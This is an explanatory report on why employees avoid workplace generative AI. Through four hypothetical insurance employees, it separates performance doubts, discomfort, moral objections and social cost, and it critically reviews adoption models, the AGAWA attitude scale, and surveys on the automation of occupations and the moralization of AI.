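# Moral resistance to working with AI: how employees' discomfort and objections affect its adoption

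## Four reasons why workers hold back from AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. The term now also covers agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. Many employers provide generative AI, but many of their employees use it little or not at all. Managers and researchers often call this "resistance", even though employees' motives for it differ widely. Moral resistance is the narrower case of avoiding, limiting or refusing AI because one judges that using it is wrong. To an observer, it looks much like holding back for other reasons.

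A hypothetical insurance company gives four employees the same AI assistant, which summarises claim files and drafts letters to customers. None of them uses it, but their reasons differ.

Joan assesses insurance claims. She tried the AI assistant for a fortnight and twice caught it missing an exclusion deep in a policy. Since she had to check every summary anyway, she went back to reading the files herself. This is a performance objection, the judgement that AI does the task badly, unreliably or at too high a cost. She would change her mind if the assistant improved, or if a fair trial on a few hundred old claims showed that she makes more mistakes than it does. Objections like hers should fade as AI improves. Fortune (2026) reported a real one from a lawyer who found that AI made things up in legal research, even in tools designed for legal work.

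Piotr has no complaint about the quality of the AI assistant's work, but he dislikes that it greets him by name and writes "I think". His reaction is discomfort: unease, nervousness or dislike felt when working with AI or thinking of doing so. Because this is a feeling, he would never tell a colleague to stop using the assistant. Researchers try to capture such reactions with questionnaires such as the AGAWA scale, which measures how people feel about generative AI as a work associate. A more accurate model wouldn't ease Piotr's discomfort, but time might, as might practice on something unimportant or a plainer assistant that skips the small talk.

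Leila writes to bereaved families. She thinks a condolence letter that no person composed is a kind of deceit, and she would think so even if the machine's letters were kinder than hers. This is a moral objection, a judgement that using AI is wrong, either in general or for a given task. She can give reasons for this judgement, and other people can dispute them. An argument might change her mind, and so might a change in what the company does, such as telling families how it writes its letters. If nothing does, the company has to decide whether to let her write these letters without AI.

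Colin thinks the assistant is excellent and uses something similar at home. But his manager jokes about people who get the machine to do their job, and Colin does not want to be one of them. He holds back because of social cost, the standing a worker expects to lose with managers or colleagues by being seen to use AI. If his manager used the assistant openly and judged letters by their quality, Colin would start using it right away.

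These reasons often overlap. Someone with Leila's view may also find the drafts stilted, and someone with Joan's experience may come to feel uneasy whenever they open the assistant. Other employees hold back for different reasons, either because their work offers no obvious use for AI or because they have never got round to learning it.

### Fear of losing one's job

Fear of losing one's job is better treated as a source of the four reasons than as a fifth, because it can contribute to any of them. It is also growing. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported for the polling company Gallup that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year earlier.

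If Joan suspected the company of wanting fewer claims assessors, she would have a motive to look for the assistant's mistakes and remember them. Piotr's unease could turn into dread. Leila might decide that it is wrong to help a system that will put her colleagues out of work. Colin might worry less about seeming lazy than about showing his manager how little of the job needs him. In *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI*, the economist Raffaella Sadun treats a similar worry as an ordinary drawback of trying out the technology. She points out that experimenting takes time, has uncertain returns and may show workers that a machine can do what they are expert in. On that account, the most skilled people have the most to lose by experimenting.

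Survey evidence suggests that frightened workers do not use AI less. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) drew on four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026. It found that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology within five years as people who used it a few times a month or year. This is probably partly because the jobs best suited to AI are also the most exposed to it, so the comparison cannot show that use causes fear. Some frightened employees avoid AI, but others presumably use it more to keep up.

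Makridis also found that among workers who gave the highest rating for feeling respected at work, the link between frequent AI use and fear of losing their job to AI was 6.8 percentage points smaller than among other workers. That difference is large, given that about 19% of all workers think AI is at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job.

### How many employees use AI at work

Uptake here means whether an employee uses AI for real work, how often, and for which tasks. Having a licence or a login does not count. The longest-running US series on generative AI comes from a survey that asks employed adults aged 18 to 64 whether they use it for their job. The share who did was 45% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

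Someone who uses AI for one email a month could answer yes to that question. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often employees use AI in general. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. About half (49%) said that their organisation had brought in AI tools.

Much of the variation in AI use comes from the work itself, since chatbots are little help with some jobs, such as driving a truck. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), by Bick, Blandin and Deming with Tyler Schumacher, summarises their survey of nearly 14,000 workers about which tasks they use AI for. Some standard measures of an occupation's exposure to AI account for roughly half of the differences in use between occupations. But they do poorly at predicting whether a particular person uses AI, because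 in most occupations some people do and most don't. Age, education and sex explain little of that difference either.

The four economists lean towards experience as the explanation. People who have used generative AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes effort early on and then helps with many tasks. That is plausible, though people who like a technology also tend to take it up sooner, so six months of use may be a sign of enthusiasm as much as a cause of it. Either way, two people with the same job and tools often make different choices, and reasons like Joan's or Leila's could be part of why.

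### What the standard models leave out

Researchers studied why people accept or reject workplace software long before generative AI, and two of their models remain standard. One, the technology acceptance model (TAM), goes back to *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989). It explains people's use of a system by their beliefs that it would improve their job performance and that using it would take little effort. In Davis's two studies, ease of use correlated with present use at 0.45 and with future use at 0.59, and usefulness correlated more strongly with both. Davis's analysis suggested that ease may matter mainly because people find an easy system more useful.

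By 2003 there were at least eight rival models. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested all eight on employees at four organisations over six months, two where using the new system was voluntary and two where it was compulsory. They then merged the models into one, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. It has four main determinants:

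- Performance expectancy: how far a person believes that the system will help them do their job better.
- Effort expectancy: how easy they think it is to use.
- Social influence: how far they believe that people who matter to them think they should use it.
- Facilitating conditions: how far they believe that the organisation and its equipment support its use.

Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary affect how much each factor matters. The model accounted for about 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system, compared with 17% to 53% for the eight older models. But when Venkatesh and colleagues tested what predicted actual use, intention and people's sense of control over using the system together accounted for only 35% to 39% of the variation.

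UTAUT fits much of what surveys now find about AI. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp (2026) looked at US employees whose organisations make AI available. Among those who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports its use, 78% were frequent users, against 44% of the others. Among those who strongly agreed that AI integrates well with their existing systems, 88% were frequent users, against 55% of the others. Brookings' *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of six European countries. The share of workers using AI ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom, and management practices, such as encouraging employees to use AI, accounted for most of the differences between countries. These correlations probably overstate what encouragement alone would do, since managers presumably push AI hardest where it already works.

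Joan fits the unified model easily because she doesn't expect AI to improve her performance much. Colin fits under social influence, which discourages him from using AI because the people who matter to him seem to think he shouldn't. Piotr's anxiety fits less well. Anxiety predicted intention early in the study but not later, and Venkatesh and colleagues gave it no direct role in the model.

Leila's objection has no clear place in TAM or UTAUT. One of the older theories included "compatibility", which covered an innovation's fit with people's existing values. UTAUT folds compatibility into facilitating conditions, where the survey questions are about fit with a person's working style. Social influence covers what other people think Leila should do, but her objection is her own. A general attitude towards using the system might have captured it, but the final version of TAM dropped attitude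 and UTAUT gives attitude no direct effect.

This probably did little harm in 2003, when few employees thought it immoral to use a new database. It matters more with AI. By Kemp's figures, 43% of non-users in workplaces with AI say they oppose it on ethical grounds. The models may well still predict that people who think AI is wrong will avoid it, because those people will usually rate it as less useful too. But a manager who relied on such a prediction would misunderstand why Leila avoids AI and offer her the remedy that suits Joan.

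### Algorithm aversion

A performance objection like Joan's should depend on how well the software performs, but there is good evidence that people's confidence does not always do so. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who had to choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were especially reluctant to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person after the same mistake. The tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err is now known as algorithm aversion.

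If Joan shares it, two missed exclusions may matter more to her than the five a colleague missed last year. Her objection would still fade as the assistant improved, but more slowly than its record justified.

A year later, the same three researchers found a way to weaken the effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts, with rewards for accuracy. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, so the 2015 result does not describe a fixed distaste for machines.

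It is uncertain how far this applies to generative AI. The experiments used numerical forecasts, which are clearly right or wrong, while a paragraph often isn't. A drafting assistant seems to provide the remedy already, since anyone can edit a draft. An agent that settles a claim from start to finish removes that control, so aversion might return. None of this applies to Leila, who never doubted that the letters were good.

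### Matching the remedy to the reason

The integrative review *Confronting and alleviating AI resistance in the workplace* also divides resistance into kinds, but different ones: fear, inefficacy and antipathy. Fear is distress about threats from AI, mainly to one's job but also to health and safety. Inefficacy is an employee's real or perceived inability to work with AI. Antipathy is dislike that makes a person want to avoid AI, and it includes scepticism, distrust and resentment over privacy, ethics or jobs. The review draws on several fields without a formal search protocol, and it offers propositions for others to test.

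Inefficacy is a useful addition because an employee who cannot get a sensible answer from the assistant mostly needs an hour of one-to-one help. Antipathy is less useful for choosing a remedy because it groups Piotr's dislike with Leila's judgement and could also include some of Joan's scepticism. Colin does not obviously fit any of the four categories. The review does warn against relying solely on training or counselling, and the insurance company's case shows why.

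The company sees only four inactive accounts. It could ask why, but telling a manager "it makes mistakes" is safer than saying "I think we are deceiving these families." Colin's reason is the hardest to admit because he fears the opinion of the person asking, so the company is left to guess. If it mistakes Joan's objection for nerves and sends her on a confidence-building course, the worst outcome is that the course works, she stops checking the summaries, and the company starts paying claims it doesn't owe. If it assumes Leila shares Joan's objection, it pays for a better model and she goes on writing her own letters. If it mistakes Colin's silence for a moral objection and excuses him, it exempts someone who wanted to use the assistant all along. The company has to find out each person's reason before it spends money on a remedy, and it can't learn that from login records.

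## How discomfort with an AI colleague has been measured

A questionnaire is the cheapest way for an employer to ask many people why they avoid its AI assistant. Several questionnaires about AI existed by 2025, but Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, judged that none suited their purpose. They wanted to measure attitudes to generative AI as a colleague rather than a tool, including moral objections, which most of the older questionnaires leave out.

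The AGAWA scale (Attitudes to Generative AI as Work Associate) has four statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The score is the average of the four ratings, and answering takes about a minute. Its developers compared the scores of 296 students with their fears and beliefs about AI, and concluded that employers should introduce staff to AI through games or shared team tasks. The comparison is useful, but it only weakly supports that advice.

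### From eight statements to four

The respondents were students at 24 Polish higher education institutions, who answered online between early February and mid-March 2025. The team recruited them with a QR code on a slide before classes, flyers in student groups on Facebook and LinkedIn, and university email. It received 316 responses and kept 296 after excluding people who were not students or were over 31. The remaining respondents had an average age of 21, and about 60% studied social sciences, mostly psychology or cognitive science.

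The students rated eight statements about generative AI. The team adapted some of them from its earlier survey of artists in the video game industry and based those about usefulness on TAM and UTAUT. Agreeing with any of the statements counts as a favourable answer.

| | Statement, in brief | In the final scale? |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Companies that use generative AI will soon have an edge over those that don't | Yes |
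| S2 | Companies should use it as much as the law allows, to be as efficient as possible | Yes |
| S3 | It does not threaten my future job | No |
| S4 | It will help me in my professional work | Yes |
| S5 | I don't fear that it will soon replace knowledge workers completely | No |
| S6 | It will not overtake human intellect in my lifetime | No |
| S7 | I have no moral objection to using it as help at work | Yes |
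| S8 | I could explain to someone how it works | No |

To choose among the items, the team used principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together from person to person. S1, S2, S4 and S7 formed the strongest group, with loadings (each answer's correlation with the group's shared pattern) between 0.77 and 0.80. S3, S5 and S6 also grouped together somewhat, but too inconsistently to make a scale, and S8 did not belong with the main four. These choices make statistical sense, but they remove every question about job loss, so a student who was terrified of being replaced could still score 7.

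The final four AGAWA statements have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. It rises with the number of questions and their average correlation, so 0.80 is respectable for such a short scale. Four questions with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80, so any two AGAWA answers typically correlate at about 0.5. One answer therefore typically accounts for only a quarter of the variation in another (0.5² = 0.25).

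The team also reported a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of questions fits the data. The fit was good by the usual standards, but the model presumably covered all eight statements, not just the four in the scale. The published figures are consistent with each other only if the model had 18 degrees of freedom, and a one-factor model of four questions has two. The team also apparently tested the model on the same students whose answers had suggested the grouping.

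Nine experts then judged whether each of the four statements was relevant to attitudes towards AI as a workplace collaborator. The team mixed in four decoys, such as a claim that generative AI will let almost anyone become an artist, and set the pass mark at 70% of the experts. Between 78% and 100% judged each AGAWA statement relevant, compared with 11% to 56% for the decoys. S1 and S2, the statements about companies, scored lowest of the four, with seven of the nine experts judging each relevant. S1 is an especially odd measure of attitude because it is a business forecast, and someone could agree with it while dreading the result.

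### What the average hides

Leila, who thinks it deceitful to send bereaved families a letter that no person wrote, might answer like this. She expects companies that use generative AI to get ahead (6), but doesn't think they should use it wherever the law allows (3). She expects it to help her in her work (6). She disagrees with the statement that she has no moral objection to using it (2). Her score is (6 + 3 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 4.25.

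The students' average was 4.30, and Sikorski and colleagues treat any score above 4 as favourable. By their measure, Leila is a typical respondent who mildly favours AI. Someone with no strong opinions who answered 4, 4, 4 and 5 would get the same score as Leila.

The score is the average of four statements, so a moral objection can lower it by only a limited amount. Changing the answer to the moral statement from 7 (no objection) to 1 (the strongest possible objection) lowers the score by 6 / 4 = 1.5 points, about one standard deviation (1.41) in this sample. A person who answered 1 to the moral statement and 7 to the other three would still score 5.5, well above the average score.

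Such combinations are probably uncommon, since people who object morally to AI mostly rate it lower on the other statements too. The team put the answers in a public repository, so the combinations would be easy to count. They hardly matter when comparing large groups, but they matter a great deal if an employer uses the score to make decisions about one person. Sikorski and colleagues suggest using the scale in recruitment. An employer would learn more from the four separate answers than from their average, though job applicants would presumably guess which answers the employer wanted.

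Longer questionnaires avoid some of this. *Attitudes towards artificial intelligence at work* (Park, Woo and Kim, 2024) presents a scale of 25 statements, developed using three samples totalling 2,841 people. Its six dimensions include the perceived quality of AI, anxiety about using it and job insecurity. Scores on these would distinguish Joan, who doubts the assistant's accuracy, from Piotr, who dislikes its chatty manner. None of the six is about morality, so Leila's objection would still go unrecorded. Sikorski and colleagues thought this scale came closest to what they needed, but it was long and had no validated Polish version.

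AGAWA has no question about feelings, so Piotr could score highly on it however uncomfortable he felt. None of its four statements mentions a colleague, and S4 and S7 are about support and assistance, which a tool could also provide. The team had to use other scales to measure discomfort.

### Three scales borrowed from research on robots

Some measures of discomfort with AI colleagues came from research on robots. A Japanese team wrote the Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale in 2004 to measure what might discourage people from interacting with robots. Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues (2015), in *Polish Version of the Negative Attitude Toward Robots Scale (NARS-PL)*, translated it and tried it on 213 people, who first watched a short film of one of three robots. The robots ranged from a wheeled assistant with two arms to an android modelled on a young woman. The answers fell into two groups,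 one about interacting with robots and one about robots with human traits.

Sikorski and colleagues replaced "robot" with "artificial intelligence" and used both groups as separate scales, along with a third scale about human uniqueness:

- **Fear of interacting with AI.** People rate statements such as that they would feel uneasy in a job that required them to use AI, or paranoid talking with it. Cronbach's alpha was 0.83. The team dropped a statement about feeling nervous just standing in front of a robot, which makes little sense for software.
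- **Fear of human-like AI.** Here the statements include feeling uneasy if AI really had emotions, and hating the idea of AI making judgements. Alpha was 0.73.
- **Belief in human uniqueness.** Each statement names something that AI will never have or do, however sophisticated it becomes, such as being conscious, having morality or using language as people do. Alpha was 0.83.

The belief scale is the most thoroughly tested. *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) describes seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. The scale was designed to identify people who tend to deny robots the hallmarks of humanity, whatever a particular robot looks like. The belief was associated with negative attitudes to robots, but it isn't itself a form of discomfort, because a person can be certain that no machine will ever be conscious and still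 be comfortable using one.

The two fear scales also measure things other than discomfort. The one about interaction includes worries that depending on AI too much could end badly and that AI could be a bad influence on children, which are opinions people can argue about. It also includes nervousness about operating the machine in front of other people, which is close to Colin's fear of what his manager would think. Leila might well hate the idea of AI making judgements, but for moral reasons.

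The scale about human-like AI fits Piotr better, though not perfectly. Its statements are about AI that has emotions, while he is bothered by software that only imitates a person.

### What the correlations show

As Sikorski and colleagues expected, students who scored higher on the three borrowed scales had lower AGAWA scores. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

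| Measure | Correlation with AGAWA score | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of interacting with AI | −0.56 | 32% |
| Fear of human-like AI | −0.44 | 19% |
| Belief in human uniqueness | −0.23 | 5% |
| How often the student uses generative AI | 0.57 | 32% |

The study's table lists the correlation with frequency of use as −0.57, which would mean that students who like AI use it less. The text, the hypothesis and the conclusions all give it as positive, so the minus sign is almost certainly an error.

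In a regression based on the published correlations, the three borrowed scales together account for about 33% of the variation in students' AGAWA scores, barely more than fear of interacting does alone. The scales overlap heavily. The two fears correlate with each other at 0.66, and each correlates with belief in human uniqueness at about 0.50. Adding up the three scales' separate shares would give more than half, but that total counts the overlap more than once.

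Among students with the same fear of interacting with AI, belief in human uniqueness has almost no remaining relationship with the AGAWA score (about 0.07, and in the opposite direction). Sikorski and colleagues suggest that people who hold the belief strongly see the line between humans and machines as sacred, so a creative or empathetic AI provokes unease or moral resistance. That may be right if the belief causes the unease, but the results would look much the same if people felt uneasy first and then used the belief to justify it.

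The ranking of the three scales seems reliable. In *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, Juranek and Pochwatko (2026) gave 332 respondents, with an average age of 38, the three scales in their original robot wording and ATTARI-12, a questionnaire about AI in general. ATTARI-12 scores had correlations of −0.72 with fear of interaction, −0.56 with fear of human-like robots and −0.27 with belief in human uniqueness.

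These figures are all larger than the AGAWA ones, probably in part because ATTARI-12 includes statements about feelings, such as "I have strong negative emotions about AI." The data were also noisy. On one recruitment platform, 42% of respondents failed an attention check, and Juranek and Pochwatko excluded them.

They also found that ATTARI-12 fitted the data well only when they allowed for the effect of negatively worded statements. That is a reason for some caution about AGAWA, in which every statement is favourable to AI. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will score too high, and a hurried reader could easily get S7 wrong, because agreeing with it means that they do *not* object.

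### From the survey to games and team tasks

Sikorski and colleagues conclude that reducing people's resistance to interacting with AI, and addressing their concerns about its human-like features, should make students more willing to work with it and so raise adoption. They advise having future employees interact with an AI agent first, with as little discomfort as possible. They recommend games in which players collaborate with generative AI, or team problem-solving tasks that include it. They add that favourable attitudes could start to form in preschool and school, much as children now learn basic computer skills.

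This advice assumes that students are a good guide to employees, which is doubtful. The students were mostly predicting how AI would affect jobs they did not have yet. They also answered in early 2025, when many would have known generative AI as a chatbot and few would have worked alongside agents. *Adoption Attitudes toward Generative AI in the Game Development Industry* (Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka, 2026), a later paper involving two members of the AGAWA team, surveyed 175 students and professionals and found a sharp difference between the two groups. Professionals with little experience had more negative attitudes than either students or experienced professionals. Attitudes were positive only among professionals with about five years or more in the industry, though it is hard to know how much of that is people changing their minds and how much is the unhappiest people leaving.

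The causal direction is also uncertain. Students who like AI may use it more, as the team assumes, but using it may also lead students to like it, or something else, such as an interest in technology, may lead to both. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026), which analyzes US survey data, warns that a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effect of use on attitudes from the effect of attitudes on use. The same limitation applies to *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* (2025), a study of computing students in which heavier users of generative AI were also more positive about it.

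There are good reasons to think that using AI can shape people's attitudes to it. *In-class AI usage and university students' attitudes* draws on self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. On this view, a student who keeps using AI in class comes to think better of it, especially if they had no firm opinion before. Practice may also make AI more familiar and so less frightening.

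If using AI improves people's attitudes toward it, the AGAWA team's advice to get people to try AI early is good, and it might work even on those who are still nervous. But such an effect would weaken the claim that an employer has to reduce discomfort before people will use AI. If an interest in technology explains both use and attitudes, neither a game nor a calming introduction would achieve much.

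Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative, and they don't all agree. *Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work* covers 830 Finnish workers surveyed four times around the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers who had used robots before were later more positive about introducing them at work, which fits the idea that familiarity helps. Workers who grew more cynical about their own work were also more positive.

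*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported depending on AI more over time, while their average positive attitudes to it fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative ones from 3.45 to 3.17. People may stop having strong feelings about a tool they use all the time. If so, a higher AGAWA score is a poor sign of whether an introduction to AI has worked.

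WorkAI, a Finnish survey of workers' use of AI and their attitudes to it, may turn out to be the best source on these questions. Its fourth wave, in early 2026, reached 1,437 people, 68% of the original sample.

The AGAWA study did not test the assumption behind recommending games, which is that anything that gets people interacting with AI comfortably will change their attitude. No student in the study played a game with an AI or solved a problem in a team that included one. The recommendation is also somewhat at odds with the results, because fear of human-like AI was associated with lower scores, and a game in which the AI plays as a teammate makes it seem more like a person.

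The team also hopes that early interaction will reduce moral resistance. Its survey cannot show this, because the team compared the fear scales with the average of all four answers, not with the moral answer alone. Fear of interacting with AI could be related mainly to doubts about its usefulness. Even if uneasy people object more on moral grounds, enjoying an afternoon of games would not address Leila's concern that the bereaved families are being deceived.

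An employer could easily test the advice by choosing half of its staff at random for a few sessions with an AI teammate. It would collect all four AGAWA answers from everyone before and after the sessions, then check several months later who was using AI for real work. As next steps, Sikorski and colleagues propose surveys of knowledge workers and of people in other countries, which would show how common the pattern is but not whether a game changes anyone's mind.

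## Telling a moral objection from a doubt about performance

Asking people who avoid AI whether they would still object if it did the job better and more cheaply than a person can help an employer tell a moral objection from a doubt about performance. Joan, who doubts the assistant's accuracy, would say no. Leila, who thinks machine-written condolence letters are deceitful, would say yes. Her objection is consequence-insensitive, meaning that she would keep it even if AI proved safe and beneficial.

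The question picks out performance objections well, but the objections that remain aren't always moral. Piotr would still be uneasy with an assistant that never made a mistake. The company would also have to ask whether it is wrong for a colleague to use the assistant to tell him apart from Leila. Leila would say it is, at least for condolence letters, while Piotr would say colleagues can decide for themselves. Colin has no objection to AI and only fears his manager's jokes.

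Fear of unemployment also makes the answers harder to interpret. An AI that is better and cheaper than a claims assessor is a bigger threat to the assessor's job, so a frightened employee might object to it more than to today's version, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy or ethics. The company could add "and nobody lost their job" to the question, but this would help only if employees were willing to imagine that.

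### Public support for automating 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults for *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940 twice, first considering AI as it was, then imagining an AI that could do the job better than humans and at lower cost. Friis and Riley measured support for both automation, where AI replaces the worker, and augmentation, where it helps the worker.

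With AI as it was, the public supported automating 30% of occupations. With the superior AI, it supported automating 58%. Friis and Riley's abstract, which *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces, concludes that for most occupations people resist AI because of doubts about performance, which fade as AI improves. Support for AI as an aid to human workers was much higher, at 94% to 96% according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

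The 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, not people, so many individuals may still oppose automating a job that the public as a whole is willing to automate. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or ten per participant and about 25 per occupation. Twenty-five ratings are enough to distinguish occupations with very different scores, such as clergy and file clerks, but not to rank two with similar scores.

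The public did not support automating the other 42% of occupations, even with the superior AI. Friis and Riley describe 12% of all occupations as off limits because people find automating them morally repugnant. This 12% is presumably part of the 42%, which would leave about 30% of occupations that people neither want automated nor find repugnant to automate.

Friis and Riley developed a moral repugnance scale, from 1 to 7, to identify the occupations that are off limits to AI. It measures the perception that using AI in a given context is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits, and covers concerns about human dignity, betrayal and things that nobody should ever do. The scores below come from near the two ends of the range.

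| Occupation | Repugnance | Occupation | Repugnance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Many of the occupations with high scores involve care, emotional labour or spiritual leadership. Athletes are an exception, and they show why better performance can be irrelevant. Cars have been faster than sprinters for over a century but have not replaced them in races.

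In the occupations with the highest repugnance scores, people also kept rejecting AI when it was better and cheaper. That is reassuring, but the two measures partly overlap, because people's repugnance scores already reflect whether they think AI is wrong regardless of its benefits.

Friis and Riley then combined repugnance with AI's technical capability to define four zones, including the moral friction zone and the latent zone.

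| | Low repugnance | High repugnance |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is capable of the work** | AI can do the job and people accept it (probably many clerical jobs) | Moral friction zone: AI can do the job but people reject it (school psychologists, fraud examiners) |
| **AI is not yet capable** | Latent zone: people would accept AI but it can't do the job yet (cashiers, conveyor operators) | AI can't do the job and people don't want it to (probably childcare) |

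As AI improves, occupations move from the bottom row to the top. Those in the latent zone become jobs that AI does with public approval. Those on the right move into moral friction, so better AI should make disputes like Leila's more common even if nobody's moral views change. Friis and Riley's account also implies that support under present AI should have risen since 2025. Repeating the survey could test this.

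The zones apply less neatly inside a company, because each occupation includes many tasks. Leila wouldn't mind AI looking up a policy number, but you couldn't tell that from her occupation's average score. The participants were also mostly judging other people's jobs. A childcare worker might happily hand the paperwork to AI, and a file clerk might have strong views about AI doing a file clerk's job. So the 12% is not an estimate of how many employees would refuse to use AI.

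The occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality, even as it partly reduces inequality between men and women.

### Opponents who would not change their minds

Friis and Riley's results suggest that moral objections to AI at work are limited to a few special jobs. A second line of research suggests these objections are much harder to change. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, examines whether people oppose AI out of moral conviction or for practical reasons.

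The first study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* measured moral language in 69,890 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were roughly as moralised as those about genetically modified food and vaccines, which have both provoked moral opposition. An earlier version of the paper reports that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. These results show that the press had come to treat AI as a moral subject, but they are much weaker evidence of employees' views, since editors write headlines to attract readers.

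The next three studies (2a, 2b and 3) asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers with three features that psychologists associate with moral conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity: the use would be wrong however large its benefits and however small its risks.
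- Quantity insensitivity: a little of it is as wrong as a lot.
- Universalism: it would be wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

Universalism best separates Leila from Piotr, because disliking something doesn't imply that others should avoid it. Quantity insensitivity is a more demanding standard. Leila could reasonably think that a thousand deceptive letters are worse than one and still object to even one on moral grounds, so failing this test doesn't rule out a moral objection.

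An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, with only two studies, found that most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. It did not find this for chatbots, the fourth use and the one closest to an ordinary office assistant. If that difference is real, people who object to their employer's chatbot may be easier to persuade than the overall result suggests.

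Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor best explained attitudes to the different uses of AI. People who moralise AI art more than most also tend to moralise AI legal advice more than most. The researchers interpret this as a general moral sentiment about AI, since people who weighed the risks and benefits of each use separately should give more varied answers. This finding fits with the AGAWA study, where students' answers about moral objections rose and fell with their answers about usefulness.

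Finding a single factor doesn't show what that factor is, though. Distrust of technology companies or a general suspicion of anything new could produce the same pattern. It could also reflect a well-reasoned principle that applies to all four uses, such as an objection to AI companies training their models on other people's work without permission.

The opponents' answers were somewhat related to behaviour, since people with higher moralisation scores were later more reluctant to use AI in a task where it would have benefited them.

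### Why both results can be true

Friis and Riley averaged over everyone who rated an occupation, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' striking result covers only people who were already opposed. This may explain why the first study seems to show that most resistance fades when AI gets better, and the second that most of it doesn't.

Suppose that 25 people rate the automation of some job from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Five think it is wrong and answer 1 whatever the AI can do. The other twenty answer 4 for present AI, because they doubt it is good enough, and 6 for superior AI. The average rises from (5 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 25 = 3.4 for present AI to (5 × 1 + 20 × 6) / 25 = 5.0 for superior AI. It moves from opposition to support, although the five who object on moral grounds have not changed their answers.

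The published figures give a rough idea of how many people are like those five. If 6% of people oppose a use and just over half of them are consequence-insensitive, a little over 3% of the public would oppose it whatever its consequences. For the least popular use, which 44% oppose, the share is at least 22%, which is a large minority.

The choice of uses also matters. Friis and Riley covered nearly the whole labour market, including many jobs that few people feel strongly about, such as conveyor operation. The other team picked a handful of uses, including romantic companions, which were likely to provoke strong feelings.

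An employer can't learn from either survey how many non-users have moral objections. People who avoid AI at work aren't a random sample of the public, and 43% of those in Kemp's Gallup figures said they opposed it on ethical grounds. Presumably some of them would still object to a superior AI and others wouldn't. Gallup could find out how many by adding one question.

### Which uses people judge wrong

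*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that people's judgements of different uses of AI are quite predictable. This suggests that moral objections are not only a general sentiment about AI, and that it is possible to anticipate which tasks will provoke them. The study recruited 600 US adults who resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 589 of them. Each participant judged 12 of 100 ways to use or treat AI, so about 70 people judged each one.

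Participants marked whether each use of AI was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. The team had chosen these five qualities from twelve candidates because they best predicted people's judgements in a pilot survey. Participants then rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

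To test the five qualities, Eriksson and colleagues left out one use at a time, fitted a regression to the other 99, and predicted the missing rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. A cost-benefit analysis would miss the difference, which consists mostly of things like Leila's complaint.

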